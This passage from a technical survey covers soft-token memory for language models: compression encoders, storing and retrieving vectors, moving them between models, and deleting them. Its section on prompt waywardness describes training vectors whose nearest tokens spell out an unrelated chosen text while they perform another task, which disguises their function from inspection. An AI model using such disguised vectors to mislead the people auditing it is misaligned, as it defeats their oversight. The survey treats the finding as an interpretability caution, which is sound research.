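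Long exact strings are also hard to recover from compressed memory. When the model had to repeat a 32-digit identifier, its accuracy on the full string was less than half its accuracy on the first four digits, whereas an uncompressed model was equally accurate at both lengths. Deng and colleagues suggest that compression scatters a long string over several memory tokens, so the model can retrieve the beginning but then fail to continue correctly.

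A user's phone number or an unusual name is hard to predict from context and useless if one character is wrong. Adding a reconstruction loss raised synthetic recall at 4× compression from 40.6 to 62.0, but recall with the full text was 93.9 in the same test.

### LatentPress

*LatentPress* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) uses a much smaller encoder than ICAE's. Like Memorilla, it leaves the reader frozen. It copies the reader's first two layers, freezes the copies as well, and trains only one square matrix that converts their output into the reader's embedding space. Each reader needs its own matrix, which has between 4.2 and 26.2 million numbers, about 0.18 to 0.25% of the reader's size. The encoder combines the converted output with the original token embeddings and averages each group of neighbouring positions to get one soft token.

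For conversations, Xu and colleagues trained the matrix for 1,000 steps on general chat data. They used one loss for reconstruction and another for matching the next-token probabilities that the reader produces from the full text. They then tested it on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past conversations, giving the reader only the sessions relevant to each question. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy was 0.504 at 7.7× compression and 0.490 with the full text, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Text summaries scored 0.184, but at a higher compression of 12×.

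The main reason for the good result is that LatentPress doesn't compress what the user wrote. The user's turns enter as ordinary token embeddings, and only the assistant's longer turns become soft tokens. From the reported ratios, the user's turns make up roughly a tenth of the text, so at 7.7× compression about four-fifths of the vectors in the "compressed" memory are ordinary token embeddings. Xu and colleagues' control experiments separate the contributions of the two parts:

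| User's turns | Assistant's turns | Compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Learned soft tokens | 4.62× | 0.476 |
| Text | Plain averages of token embeddings | 4.62× | 0.325 |
| Text | Removed | 9.6× | 0.217 |
| Learned soft tokens | Text | 1.10× | 0.087 |

The second row is a rare direct test of mixtures as memories. An unweighted average of eight neighbouring token embeddings, with no training, raised accuracy from 0.217 to 0.325. The same number of learned vectors raised it to 0.476. Both kinds therefore carried usable information, but the learned ones carried more.

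The last row shows how much information the soft tokens lose. Compressing only the user's turns left about nine-tenths of the text intact, but accuracy fell sharply because most of the answers were in the other tenth. Compressing both speakers' turns at the same rate scored between 0.06 and 0.12. ICAE, which also compressed everything, scored 0.452 at about 4× compression, so the small encoder is much weaker than ICAE's when no text is left uncompressed. The small encoder is faster, however, taking 43 milliseconds to write a conversation, compared with 350 to 700 for ICAE and 407 to 645 for a text summary.

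On long documents there is no user's turn to spare, and LatentPress compresses everything equally. Xu and colleagues trained it on questions from the same collections that they used for testing, LongBench-QA, and measured F1:

| Reader | Full text | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.80 | 49.06 | 43.77 | 37.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.80 | 39.62 | 36.93 | 26.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.93 | 57.99 | 52.18 | 40.30 |

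A compressed text can't contain more information than the original, so the encoder's training is the most likely reason that readers score higher with the compressed version. The encoder learned from thousands of similar questions what to keep and perhaps also how to elicit short answers in the expected form, while the reader had no such help with the full text. A fairer comparison would add a soft prompt trained on the same questions to the full text. When Xu and colleagues trained the encoder on questions about conversations, the gains at 4× shrank to between 1.3 and 2 points, and at 8× all three readers scored lower than they did with the full text.

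At high compression, the reader model sometimes labelled a question unanswerable, repeated itself or returned nothing. It also gave well-formed but wrong answers, such as "Homeless" in response to a question about someone who was a guest in a family's home.

At 8×, the readers answered in 0.43 to 0.49 seconds, compared with 2.44 to 4.14 for the full text. This speedup may justify some lost accuracy in a system that consults the same long document many times. It doesn't justify the loss where exact wording matters, so it is sensible to keep the user's own words as text.

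### Changing the compression ratio

Most encoders work at one compression ratio, and a developer who wants another has to train another encoder. *Simple Context Compression* (2025) describes a more flexible encoder that averages groups of neighbouring hidden states, so changing the group size changes the ratio. FlexComp, from September 2026, adapts existing methods that use placeholders. For each example during fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues randomly chose 1, 10 or 34 placeholders per 510 tokens, which corresponds to compression of 510×, 51× or 15×. The resulting encoder can write memories at any of these three sizes without retraining.

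One such encoder did about as well as three encoders each trained for a single size. Across ICAE, 500xCompressor and SAC, its F1 was at most 1.3 points lower, and sometimes it was higher. But varying the number of vectors from the start of training lowered SAC's score by 2.3 points. Zhao and colleagues think the encoder first has to learn how to pack text into vectors at all.

The system can then choose a size for each text in two ways. The first starts with one vector, lets the reader answer, and writes a larger memory if the reader gave its answer a low probability. This requires the question and the original text, so it doesn't work if the system has kept only the small memory. The second uses a small network to predict the right size from the document alone, which suits memories written before any question is asked.

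With SAC, the predicted sizes gave an F1 of 53.1, compared with 53.8 when every text got 34 vectors. Assigning the same sizes at random gave 48.3, so the network does pick out the texts that need less space. The reported average compression of 159× is misleading because it averages the ratios, and the 27% of texts at 510× account for most of the result. The average memory has 19 vectors per 510 tokens, a compression of about 27×.

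More vectors did not always help. Among questions from the training collections that the model could answer at some memory size, one vector scored higher than 34 in about 12% of cases. One passage named the actors who played Mike Stivic and his wife Gloria in a television series. When asked who played Mike, the model answered correctly with one vector but named the actress who played Gloria with 34. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the extra detail in the larger memory, which gave the model more names to confuse. The series is famous, so the model may also have known the answer from its original training, in which case the single vector worked partly because it held too little detail to confuse the model.

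## Saving memory vectors and returning them to the context

After an optimiser or encoder produces a memory vector, the system has to save it, find it again among many others, and put it into the model's input.

### The life of one memory

Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, describe one of the simplest complete systems. A frozen model works through a stream of mathematics problems and saves a small soft prompt after each one:

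1. **Write.** The software starts with vectors taken from the problem's own text. The model attempts the problem several times, and a few training steps adjust the vectors to favour the answer that most attempts agree on.
2. **Save.** The software stores the vectors with a key, a single vector for finding them later. In one version, the key is the average of the memory's own vectors.
3. **Retrieve.** When a new problem arrives, the software averages its token embeddings and selects the memory whose key has the highest cosine with that average.
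4. **Insert.** The saved vectors go in front of the new problem's token embeddings.

The average in step 3 loses word order, but this matters little when the system only needs to find a similar problem. The keys are useful because each memory starts from its problem's text and changes only slightly in training. A crammed vector starts from random numbers, so a system would need to make its key some other way, for example by embedding the original text.

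A retrieved memory can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the model answers each problem both with and without the memory. If the answers differ, a separate verifier chooses between them.

The model assigns positions after the vectors are inserted. Llama and Qwen models encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on it. In Memorilla, Fallahpour and colleagues apply this rotation to the combined sequence, so 16 soft tokens occupy the first 16 positions and the question starts at the seventeenth. The rotation happens inside the layers, so a saved input vector contains no position and can go anywhere in a later input, but a saved KV cache usually contains keys already rotated for their original positions.

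The question's tokens then attend to the soft tokens as they would to earlier text. The layers need no changes because they accept any vector of the right length.

Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so soft tokens at the front cannot take in anything from the text that follows. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested placement with soft prompts that help a model find objects in images. On nine image collections, the average detection score, out of 100, was 12.4 with the soft prompt between the image and the text, 9.6 with it in front of both, and 8.9 without it. These vectors held instructions for a task, so placement may matter less for vectors that store facts.

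### What the vectors save

Sixteen vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes a number, take up

$$16 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

On Memorilla's eight benchmarks, 16 vectors replace source documents with a geometric mean length of about 6,300 tokens. A document of that length takes up only about 25 KB as plain text, so the vectors need five times as much disk space. A vector of this size saves disk space only if it replaces more than about 2,100 tokens, and even a crammed vector held fewer than that for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

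As with crammed vectors, the space saved is in the model's context. The soft tokens occupy 16 positions instead of the 6,300 that the documents would occupy. Memorilla's reader, Qwen3-8B, caches 144 KiB for each position, so the cache for this part of the input shrinks from about 886 MiB to 2.25 MiB.

The time saved depends on how much text the vectors replace. For a single document of 250 tokens, Fallahpour and colleagues measured 0.740 seconds per answer with Memorilla and 0.749 with the full text. For 512 such documents, an answer still took 0.74 seconds with Memorilla, but 19.9 seconds with the full text.

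Memorilla saves one embedding of 2,560 numbers (5,120 bytes) on disk for each document, not the 16 vectors. This can be larger than the text itself. A conversation of 250 tokens is about 1,000 bytes of text, and FactKG's typical document, a single fact of 13 tokens, is about 50 bytes. However, a system that searches its documents by embedding already has these embeddings on disk.

*One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also notes that such vectors are larger than the pieces of text they replace, but its system saves storage with images, which can take up megabytes each.

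### Memorilla: one store, a new memory for every question

Memorilla builds its soft tokens in two stages. In the first, a frozen encoder turns each document into an embedding $z_i$, without knowing what anyone will ask. The second begins when a question arrives:

1. The encoder embeds the question as well.
2. Sixteen trained vectors, called slots, each receive the same update from the question's embedding. They remain distinct because they started from different values.
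3. Each slot attends to every document embedding in the store, twice in succession.
4. A trained matrix converts the slots from 2,560 to 4,096 numbers, and the results go in front of the question as soft tokens.

Leaving out normalisation and some other details, step 3 changes a slot $r$ as follows:

$$r \leftarrow r + \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i W^V z_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i = 1$$

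The weight $a_i$ is larger for documents that match the slot better. The sum is a weighted average of transformed document embeddings, not token embeddings. The slots then pass through further trained layers, so the resulting soft tokens need not be mixtures in the sense used here.

The vectors that Memorilla saves differ from the ones it injects. Each stored embedding represents one document in the encoder's space and stays the same for every question. The injected vectors combine the whole store for a single question and exist only while the model answers it. Examining the store therefore does not show what the model received, and the injected vectors contain only what the question drew from the store. Checking an earlier answer would require either a copy of the 16 injected vectors or the question along with the exact versions of the store, the encoder and the memory module. Dorovatas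 and colleagues' system injects the saved vectors themselves.

Fallahpour and colleagues compared Memorilla with full text, retrieval and several compression methods. Every method used the same frozen Qwen3-8B to answer. The table shows scores out of 100 on six of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Full text | Best competitor | Memorilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactKG | Check claims against a set of facts | 80.43 | 80.43 (full text) | 84.33 |
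| PersonaMem-v2 | Infer a user's preferences from old chats | 27.92 | 30.90 | 44.60 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from web pages | 52.60 | 56.60 | 57.00 |
| PersonalizationV4 | Combine facts about a user | 59.12 | 67.88 | 66.65 |
| NarrativeQA | Answer questions about books and scripts | 17.99 | 20.51 | 19.31 |
| PubMedQA | Draw a conclusion from a medical abstract | 67.00 | 69.00 | 59.00 |

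The lead over full text on FactKG is weaker evidence for the memory than it seems, because Fallahpour and colleagues trained the memory module on the benchmark's own training questions, while the model that read the full text had no such training. They also ran control experiments with a smaller reader. In one variant, the slots attended to the documents without first receiving the question. This variant scored 78.72% on FactKG, and its score changed by only 0.04 points when random noise replaced every document embedding. It had evidently learned to do the task without using the documents, as a soft prompt would. Memorilla itself scored 82.56% with this reader and lost 5.93 points when noise replaced the documents. The stored documents therefore contribute about six points of its score, and training accounts for much of the rest.

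On NarrativeQA, Memorilla beat retrieval of the 50 most similar passages by 7.02 points on "how" questions and 4.91 on "why" questions. It lost by 3.45 points on "who" questions and 2.93 on "which" questions. The answers to those are often names that appear word for word in a retrieved passage. PubMedQA is a small test, where ten points is ten questions, but the result makes sense because the abstracts average only 324 tokens. Compressing them gains little and can lose the figures the conclusion depends on.

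The 16 vectors work as a set rather than as separate notes. When the model was given only the first four, its PersonaMem-v2 score fell from 44.60% to 26.58%, barely above the 25.64% it scored with no documents. Examining the vectors one at a time could therefore miss information that the model gets only from the whole set.

Fallahpour and colleagues also gave the memory to an agent that plays TextWorld, a text game about exploring rooms and using objects. The system saves each completed turn as a new document and computes eight new soft tokens before the next move. The agent receives these vectors in addition to its full history as text. Adding them raised its average success rate on 40 held-out games from 18.6% to 24.2%. An untrained memory module lowered it to 15.3%, so the gain did not come simply from adding eight vectors.

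### Letting the model choose the memory

In the systems above, separate software selects what to retrieve. *TokMem* (Wu, Hao and Mou, 2025) instead uses the model's own next-token prediction to select memories. Each memory is a procedure, such as answering a type of question or using a software tool. *TokMem* adds one new token to the vocabulary for each procedure and trains only that token's embedding. The embedding starts as an average of existing ones, but training can move it anywhere in the embedding space.

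After reading a request, the model assigns a probability to every token, including the memory tokens. If a memory token is the most probable, the software feeds its embedding back as the next input, and the model continues with the answer. The same vector serves as both the key and the memory. Because it comes after the request, it can attend to the request's words, which a memory placed before the request cannot do.

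With 1,000 procedures, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the right one 97.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% for an ordinary embedding search. Its answers scored 64.8 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, up from 42.6 when the model received retrieved examples as text and 61.6 when low-rank adapters were trained on the tasks.

New memories can crowd out old ones. The model scores a token by multiplying its final hidden state with that token's vector, so a vector 1.5 times as long gets a score 1.5 times as large if the direction is the same. Newly trained embeddings tend to grow long, and so they win too often. TokMem therefore shortens each new embedding $m_i$ to the average length $\bar n$ of the old ones, without changing its direction:

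$$m_i \leftarrow m_i \, \frac{\bar n}{\lVert m_i \rVert}$$

Chaining several tools worked less well with a completely frozen model. The frozen Llama model's average score for choosing the right tools was 82.8. Briefly training the model itself on other tools raised the score to 99.1.

The model has to output a memory token to use it, so people can tell from a log of its output which procedure it recalled and when. To find out what the vector makes the model do, they still have to read the label the vector's maker gave it or observe the model's behaviour.

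### Soft tokens inside an agent's run

Software agents accumulate long histories of commands and results, much of which they no longer need word for word. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten these histories without training an encoder. Its vectors enter at a middle layer, so they are not soft tokens as defined here, although the paper uses that name.

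The method relies on models that combine attention with a recurrent state, a block of numbers of fixed size that the model updates at every token. The early layers process the whole history. The software then checks how well the state already predicted each token's value vector $v$:

$$\chi = \frac{\text{size of } (v - \hat v)}{\text{size of } v}$$

Here $\hat v$ is the prediction. A small $\chi$ means that the token added little new. A second check tests whether the value can still be read from the state at the end of the tool's output, in case later tokens have overwritten it. The software groups the positions that pass both checks and replaces each group with the average of its hidden states. The remaining layers process the shorter sequence, and later steps reuse its smaller cache.

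Identifiers, numbers and other exact values stay as ordinary tokens. On AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks through simulated apps, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 33.33% of the time with compression and 32.14% without. When the software could also compress exact values, success fell to 20.83%. One wrong character in an identifier can make a command fail, and the agent then takes more steps trying to recover. This agrees with the earlier finding that compressed memories lose long exact strings.

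Averaging contributed little, since success was still 32.74% when the software deleted the selected positions instead. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing well which positions to drop and which to keep unchanged. The compression reduced attention calculations by about 19% on AppWorld and by 60% on a set of office tasks.

### Why a saved vector belongs to one model

A saved vector's meaning depends on the weights of the model that reads it. Suppose someone copies a model whose embeddings have two numbers each, swaps the numbers in every embedding, and rearranges the weights to match. The copy gives the same answer as the original to every text. But if "cat" is (2, 0) and "dog" is (0, 2) in the original, they are swapped in the copy, so a saved vector (2, 0) means "cat" in the original and "dog" in the copy. Saving text avoids this problem because each model looks up its own embeddings.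 Models trained separately differ in far more than the order of the numbers, and often in how many numbers each vector has.

A saved vector may still partly work in a newer model from the same family. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tested this by loading soft prompts made for Qwen3-VL-8B into Qwen3.5-9B. The prompts raised the average detection score from 10.8 to 14.7 on the original model, but only from 9.9 to 10.7 on the newer one. On the newer model, they helped on 13 of the 20 image collections and hurt on the other seven.

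On 18 of the 20 collections, the newer model still did better with the raw vectors than with a text prompt describing them. The text prompt summarized image descriptions that the original model had written with the soft prompt active. The summary may have been poor, so this does not show that text in general transfers worse.

Transfer between models is harder when their vectors differ in length. *CoSPED* (2025) rescaled a soft prompt from a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model to fit the 2.7-billion-parameter version, and the prompt lost its distinctive effect. *LatentPort* (2026) had more success passing the recurrent state of a 4-billion-parameter model, together with a translated KV cache, to a 9-billion-parameter model, which could then continue without processing the earlier text. But the two models were closely matched, and the paper presents the result only as a demonstration that such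 a transfer is possible.

Without a tested way to convert the vectors, a developer has to make them again for the new model. *IterCOMP* (2026) describes this as a serious practical drawback of soft prompts, along with the lack of access to the model's internals in many commercial services.

Memorilla depends on two models, an encoder and a reader, which can change at different times. If the reader changes, the stored embeddings remain valid, but the memory module needs retraining. If the encoder changes, the system must embed every document again and retrain the module. Fallahpour and colleagues tested only Qwen encoders with Qwen readers, so they do not know how well the method works across model families.

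A partly updated store can fail without any error message. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) replaced one version of a search encoder with the next. Both versions produced vectors of 1,024 numbers, so old and new vectors fitted in the same index. Re-embedding all the stored text improved answer accuracy by 11.90 percentage points, while re-embedding only half improved it by 4.96. Their system uses the vectors only to find text, but Memorilla also uses them as the content of memories, so a mixed store could distort the memories themselves.

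*MIGRO* (2026) avoids most of these problems by saving the text's exact token IDs and creating the input vectors only when a model needs them. A Phi model given records written with a Qwen model scored 49.73 on questions about long conversations, compared with 49.65 when it rebuilt the memory from the full history. For a history of a million tokens, MIGRO's records take about 1.9 MB, while storing one Memorilla embedding for every 250 tokens would take about 20 MB.

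### Correcting and deleting

A person can correct a text memory by editing the wrong sentence, but no single number in a memory vector holds a user's address. The practical way to correct a vector is to change the source text and encode it again, so the system must keep the source. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair written notes for a new model from the notes alone, none of 48 attempts reached 90% of the accuracy of notes the new model had made itself. With the original history, 34 of 48 attempts did so in one direction of transfer. Vectors are likely to be at least as hard to repair, because nobody can see what is missing.

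Keeping a separate vector for each document limits the work needed for an update. Memorilla re-encodes only the document that changed, which takes about 23 milliseconds for a short one, and uses the new version for the next question. An ICAE memory needs a new pass over the whole passage, and a crammed vector needs a new optimisation run.

Adding a correction as a new document is riskier than replacing the old one. MIGRO gives the example of a project budget that starts at 17, then changes to 18 and then 19. If the records are kept separate and dated, a system can retrieve both the current budget and the original one. A system that combines every document into 16 vectors has to learn which figure applies, and its attention may give weight to all three.

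A whole memory is easy to delete. An operator can remove a user's embeddings from Memorilla without retraining anything, and can remove a TokMem procedure by deleting its token. Deleting only the source text is not enough, because stored embeddings can still encode sensitive information, as Fallahpour and colleagues warn. The operator must also remove any logged soft tokens and saved caches made from them.

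Removing one fact from a vector that holds many requires encoding the remaining text again. In systems that build each memory on the previous one, the fact may also have spread to later vectors. An AutoCompressor, for example, takes the summary vectors of earlier segments as input when it produces the next ones. If a user asks for something in the first segment to be removed, the operator has to recompute every later vector, because each may contain a trace of it.

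## Why the nearest words do not reveal what a vector stores

An operator who wants to correct or delete a fact must first find out which vectors store it. The easiest way to inspect a vector, which requires no training, is to list the tokens whose embeddings are most similar to it. For trained vectors, this list can be badly misleading, even though it consists of real vocabulary entries and looks like a translation.

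### Listing the closest tokens

For a vector $v$ and each token embedding $e_i$, the software computes the cosine

$$\cos(v, e_i) = \frac{v \cdot e_i}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert}$$

and lists the tokens with the highest values, often the top five. Keeping only the top token for each vector turns a soft prompt into a string of text, called its nearest-token projection. Some researchers rank tokens by the dot product $v \cdot e_i$ instead, which favours tokens with long embeddings.

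Suppose vectors have three numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" at (1, 0, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1, 0). A mixture of 0.9 "cat" and 0.1 "dog" is (0.9, 0.1, 0). Its cosines are 0.99 with "cat" and 0.11 with "dog", so the list is right. (Mixtures of many tokens are harder to read, because different mixtures can give the same vector.)

Suppose training has produced the vector (0.3, 0.1, 3), and the model answers in Spanish when the third number is positive and in German when it is negative. The cosines are 0.10 and 0.03, so "cat" again comes first, although the vector has nothing to do with cats. The vector (0.3, 0.1, −3) gives the same list and cosines but makes the model answer in German.

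In a real model, the token embeddings together span every direction, so every part of a vector affects its similarity to at least one token. But each token embedding covers only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If $v$ has a cosine of $c$ with its nearest token, a share $1 - c^2$ of its squared length is perpendicular to that token. This share is 2% at a cosine of 0.99 and 91% at 0.3.

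### Sensible neighbours, unreadable prompts

Early results suggested that the nearest words might reveal what a vector stores. In 2021, Lester and colleagues listed the five nearest tokens for vectors in their trained T5 prompts and found groups of closely related words, such as "technology" in several forms, or "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random vectors did not produce such groups. The possible answers also appeared among the neighbours, even when training started from random numbers. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions of which about a fifth concern nature or science, had many neighbours such as "science" and "engineering".

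However, the nearest tokens of a whole prompt made little sense when read in order. Lester and colleagues suggested that the prompts might prepare the model for a subject area. That would fit the word groups, but it explains little of what a prompt makes the model do.

Later work found that the token nearest to a trained vector often shows only where training started. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, 84 to 100% of the trained vectors across six models were still nearest to their starting token, even though training had moved the vectors far from that token in five of the models.

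In a space with thousands of dimensions, we should expect a vector to stay closest to its starting token even after a large shift. Suppose a vector starts at a token embedding of length 1, and training adds a perpendicular shift of length 3. Its cosine with the starting token falls to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. If the other 128,000 embeddings in a Llama-sized table pointed in random directions, the closest of them would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the new vector. The starting token would still be the nearest, although 90% of the vector's squared length came from training.

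A vector's nearest words can change with the training settings. *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that trained prompts may end up far from the token embeddings, depending on the starting values and the training step size. Its evidence includes two-dimensional plots, which can distort the distances between vectors that have many more dimensions.

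*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* gives the clearest example of vectors that store different things but have the same nearest words. In its arithmetic experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model received short lists of numbers with ten trained vectors in place of an instruction. Two of these ten-vector prompts were trained for adding and two for multiplying, and with them the model solved 86 to 100% of new problems. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with cosines of about 0.80 to 0.82. Even at these high cosines, about a third of each vector's squared length lies outside the symbol's direction, and the nearest tokens do not show whether the model will add or multiply.

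### Prompt waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked how far this mismatch can go. They tried to train prompts that perform one task well while their nearest tokens spell out an unrelated text of the experimenter's choice. To do this, they added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L'(p) = L_{\text{task}}(p) + \gamma \, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert p_j - e(t_j) \rVert^2$$

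Here $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the prompt's vectors and $e(t_j)$ is the embedding of the $j$-th token in the chosen text. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second pulls each vector towards its assigned token. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull, and 0.01 worked well in all the tests.

The main experiments used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and five classification tasks. The 62 target texts consisted of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection. For each text, Khashabi and colleagues also trained an ordinary prompt of the same length, with $\gamma = 0$. Both prompts started from the embeddings of the target text, and every result is an average over three training runs. The last column compares the projection with the target text, where 100 means the words match completely.

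| Task | Ordinary prompt | Prompt pulled towards unrelated text | Relative drop | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1 |
| SST-5, film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2 |
| AGNews, news topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4 |
| Subj, subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9 |
| TREC, types of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1 |

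On four of the five tasks, performance stayed within 2% of the ordinary prompt's. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews, though its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

Disguising a prompt as the target text reduced accuracy less in larger models. On SST-2, accuracy fell by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and by 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion. Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With four vectors, the overlap with the target text stayed below 60, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete and accuracy fell only slightly.

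Khashabi and colleagues also trained each prompt to project to a correct description of its own task. Performance dropped by an average of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for prompts that projected to unrelated texts, so projecting to a correct description gave no advantage.

Some information about the task did appear in the projections when the match was imperfect. One target sentence for SST-5 ended in "passive sheep". In a slightly looser match, "passive" became "terrible", which is one of the task's five labels, and accuracy rose from 51.2 to 53.6%. Lester and colleagues had also seen answer labels among the neighbours, so a nearest-token list can contain a real clue. But a reader can't tell from the list alone whether a word is such a clue or one that someone planted or that training left in place.

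The experiment shows that misleading vectors exist and are easy to make, but not how often ordinary training produces them. The arithmetic prompts are better evidence on that point, because nobody deliberately placed them near a musical symbol.

### The part that the projection discards

Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons for waywardness. The first is geometric. Suppose the token embedding closest to "cat" is "cats", at a distance of 1. Any vector less than 0.5 from "cat" must be more than 0.5 from every other token, so its nearest token is "cat". There are infinitely many such vectors, and the projection maps them all to "cat".

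The second reason is that a model can respond very differently to vectors within that region. Its first layer uses the whole vector, including the part perpendicular to the nearest token, and every later layer can amplify small differences. Khashabi and colleagues argue that deeper networks can do this more, which would explain the effect of model size. But the largest GPT-2 also has longer vectors than the smallest (1,600 numbers compared with 768), which leaves more room for content that the projection misses, and their test doesn't separate the two explanations.

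If the difference between a trained vector and its nearest token matters, replacing the vector with that token should lose most of the effect. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports this test for prompts that help a model find objects in images. On eight image collections, the trained vectors raised the detection score by an average of 4.8 points, while their nearest text tokens raised it by only 1.2. The tokens kept about a third of the gain on six of the collections and did worse than no prompt on the other two.

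The nearest tokens therefore helped here, but it is unclear why. They had stayed close to the blank-space token from which training started, so they hardly described the objects. Comparing them with arbitrary tokens would show whether it mattered which tokens were used.

### Meaningless lists, working vectors

A vector can store information even when its nearest tokens are gibberish. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a prompt of four vectors that makes Gemma 3 4B give concise answers. The vectors' nearest tokens were "London" and unrelated words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosines of about 0.09. Yet the prompt closed 97% of the gap between the model's normal next-token probabilities and those it gives when told to be concise.

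A cosine of 0.09 is no better than chance. Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 token embeddings of 2,560 numbers each, and if they pointed in random directions, the best match for a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.09. The list should therefore have been reported as "no match" rather than as four words to interpret.

Sometimes the nearest words are uninformative because the vector is compared with the wrong set of vectors. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied 15 models that receive images as vectors. Trained networks produce these vectors, much as an encoder produces a memory. The researchers compared vectors at the input and in later layers with the embedding matrix, and also with the hidden states of words in about three million image captions. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five best matches fitted the image.

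By this measure, 32% of the image vectors were readable from the embedding matrix and 68% from the captions. The criterion is generous, since one match in five was enough, even if it related to another part of the image. But the same judge applied it to both methods, and its verdicts agreed substantially with human ones.

The vectors at the input most resembled hidden states from the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16, rather than token embeddings. Token embeddings represent words before the model has processed any context, so they may be a poor reference for a vector that already describes something in context. The embedding matrix gave readable matches for 34 to 62% of image vectors in models built on OLMo, but for fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2.

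### Training vectors to be readable

Penalising a vector for moving away from real tokens is not enough to make it readable. The waywardness experiments used such a penalty, and it kept the vectors close to real words, but those words misdescribed what the vectors did. A useful penalty would also have to make those words accurate.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish faithfulness from scrutability in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*. A prompt is faithful if its projected text behaves like the original vectors, and scrutable if a person can understand the text. They ensured faithfulness by allowing only real tokens, so converting the prompt to text discarded nothing. To encourage scrutability, they penalised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model.

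Patel and colleagues first tried PEZ, which stores continuous vectors but replaces them with their nearest tokens whenever it tests the prompt. On BoolQ, the best ordinary soft prompt for a small T5 model reached 62% accuracy, while PEZ reached 38%, the same as with no prompt. They interpreted this as a failure of PEZ to converge, so the 24-point gap is not a fair measure of the accuracy lost by making prompts readable. They did not add the perplexity penalty to PEZ.

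The second method, RLPrompt, trains a small network to choose tokens. Patel and colleagues used it to find prompts for DistilGPT2, a small model, on SST-2. Adding the perplexity penalty lowered accuracy from 81% to 71% for five-token prompts and from 78% to 69% for fifteen-token prompts.

The penalty did little to make the prompts more readable. The five-token prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", neither of which relates to film reviews. The fifteen-token prompt became mostly the word "Manager" repeated, because the penalty rewards probable text and repeated text is probable. On a second task, rewriting reviews in another style, the penalty lowered the content score by about 10%. Individual words became easier to recognise but still did not form a sentence.

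These results come from small models and only a few tasks, so the size of the performance loss may not carry over to current models. Some loss is likely whenever the vector does something that words do poorly. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, the soft prompt that made a model re-examine its mathematical results closed 86.8% of the gap to an expert model's next-token probabilities, while written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1%. Better instructions might do more, but describing the behaviour correctly was evidently not enough to produce it.

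If a memory vector had to equal one of 128,000 token embeddings, its nearest token would represent it completely, but it could carry at most 17 bits. Kuratov and colleagues got 4,866 bits from a single crammed vector. A vector that only has to stay near a token can hold more than 17 bits, but projecting it onto that token discards the extra content. A memory that used enough real tokens to hold everything would be a text memory.

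### From task prompts to stored memories

Apart from the image vectors, all the nearest-token results above come from prompts trained for a task or behaviour. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) also warns that projections mislead, but it too studies task prompts. No published study seems to have repeated the waywardness experiment, or Patel and colleagues' test, on vectors that store documents.

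The results might differ for crammed vectors because, as Tarasov and colleagues point out, a crammed vector has to encode the full content of an arbitrary text rather than an instruction for a task. A passage about a dog contains the word "dog", so its memory could have "dog" among its neighbours, much as task prompts had their answer labels among theirs.

This seems unlikely to help much with crammed vectors, since one text can have many very different vectors. *CoRoVA* (2025), which describes a code completion system, adds that a small change to a crammed vector often makes the model produce a completely different text. Such a change barely alters the cosines, so two vectors with nearly the same list of neighbours can hold unrelated passages.

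The nearest words are harder to predict for memories made by an encoder. LatentPress averages its encoder's output with the original token embeddings, so some of the passage's words may well appear among the memory's nearest neighbours. ICAE's vectors are final hidden states, which have no such direct link to the words. A simple experiment would compare how high a passage's words rank among the neighbours of its own memory and among those of a different passage's memory.

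## Reading a vector by running the model on it

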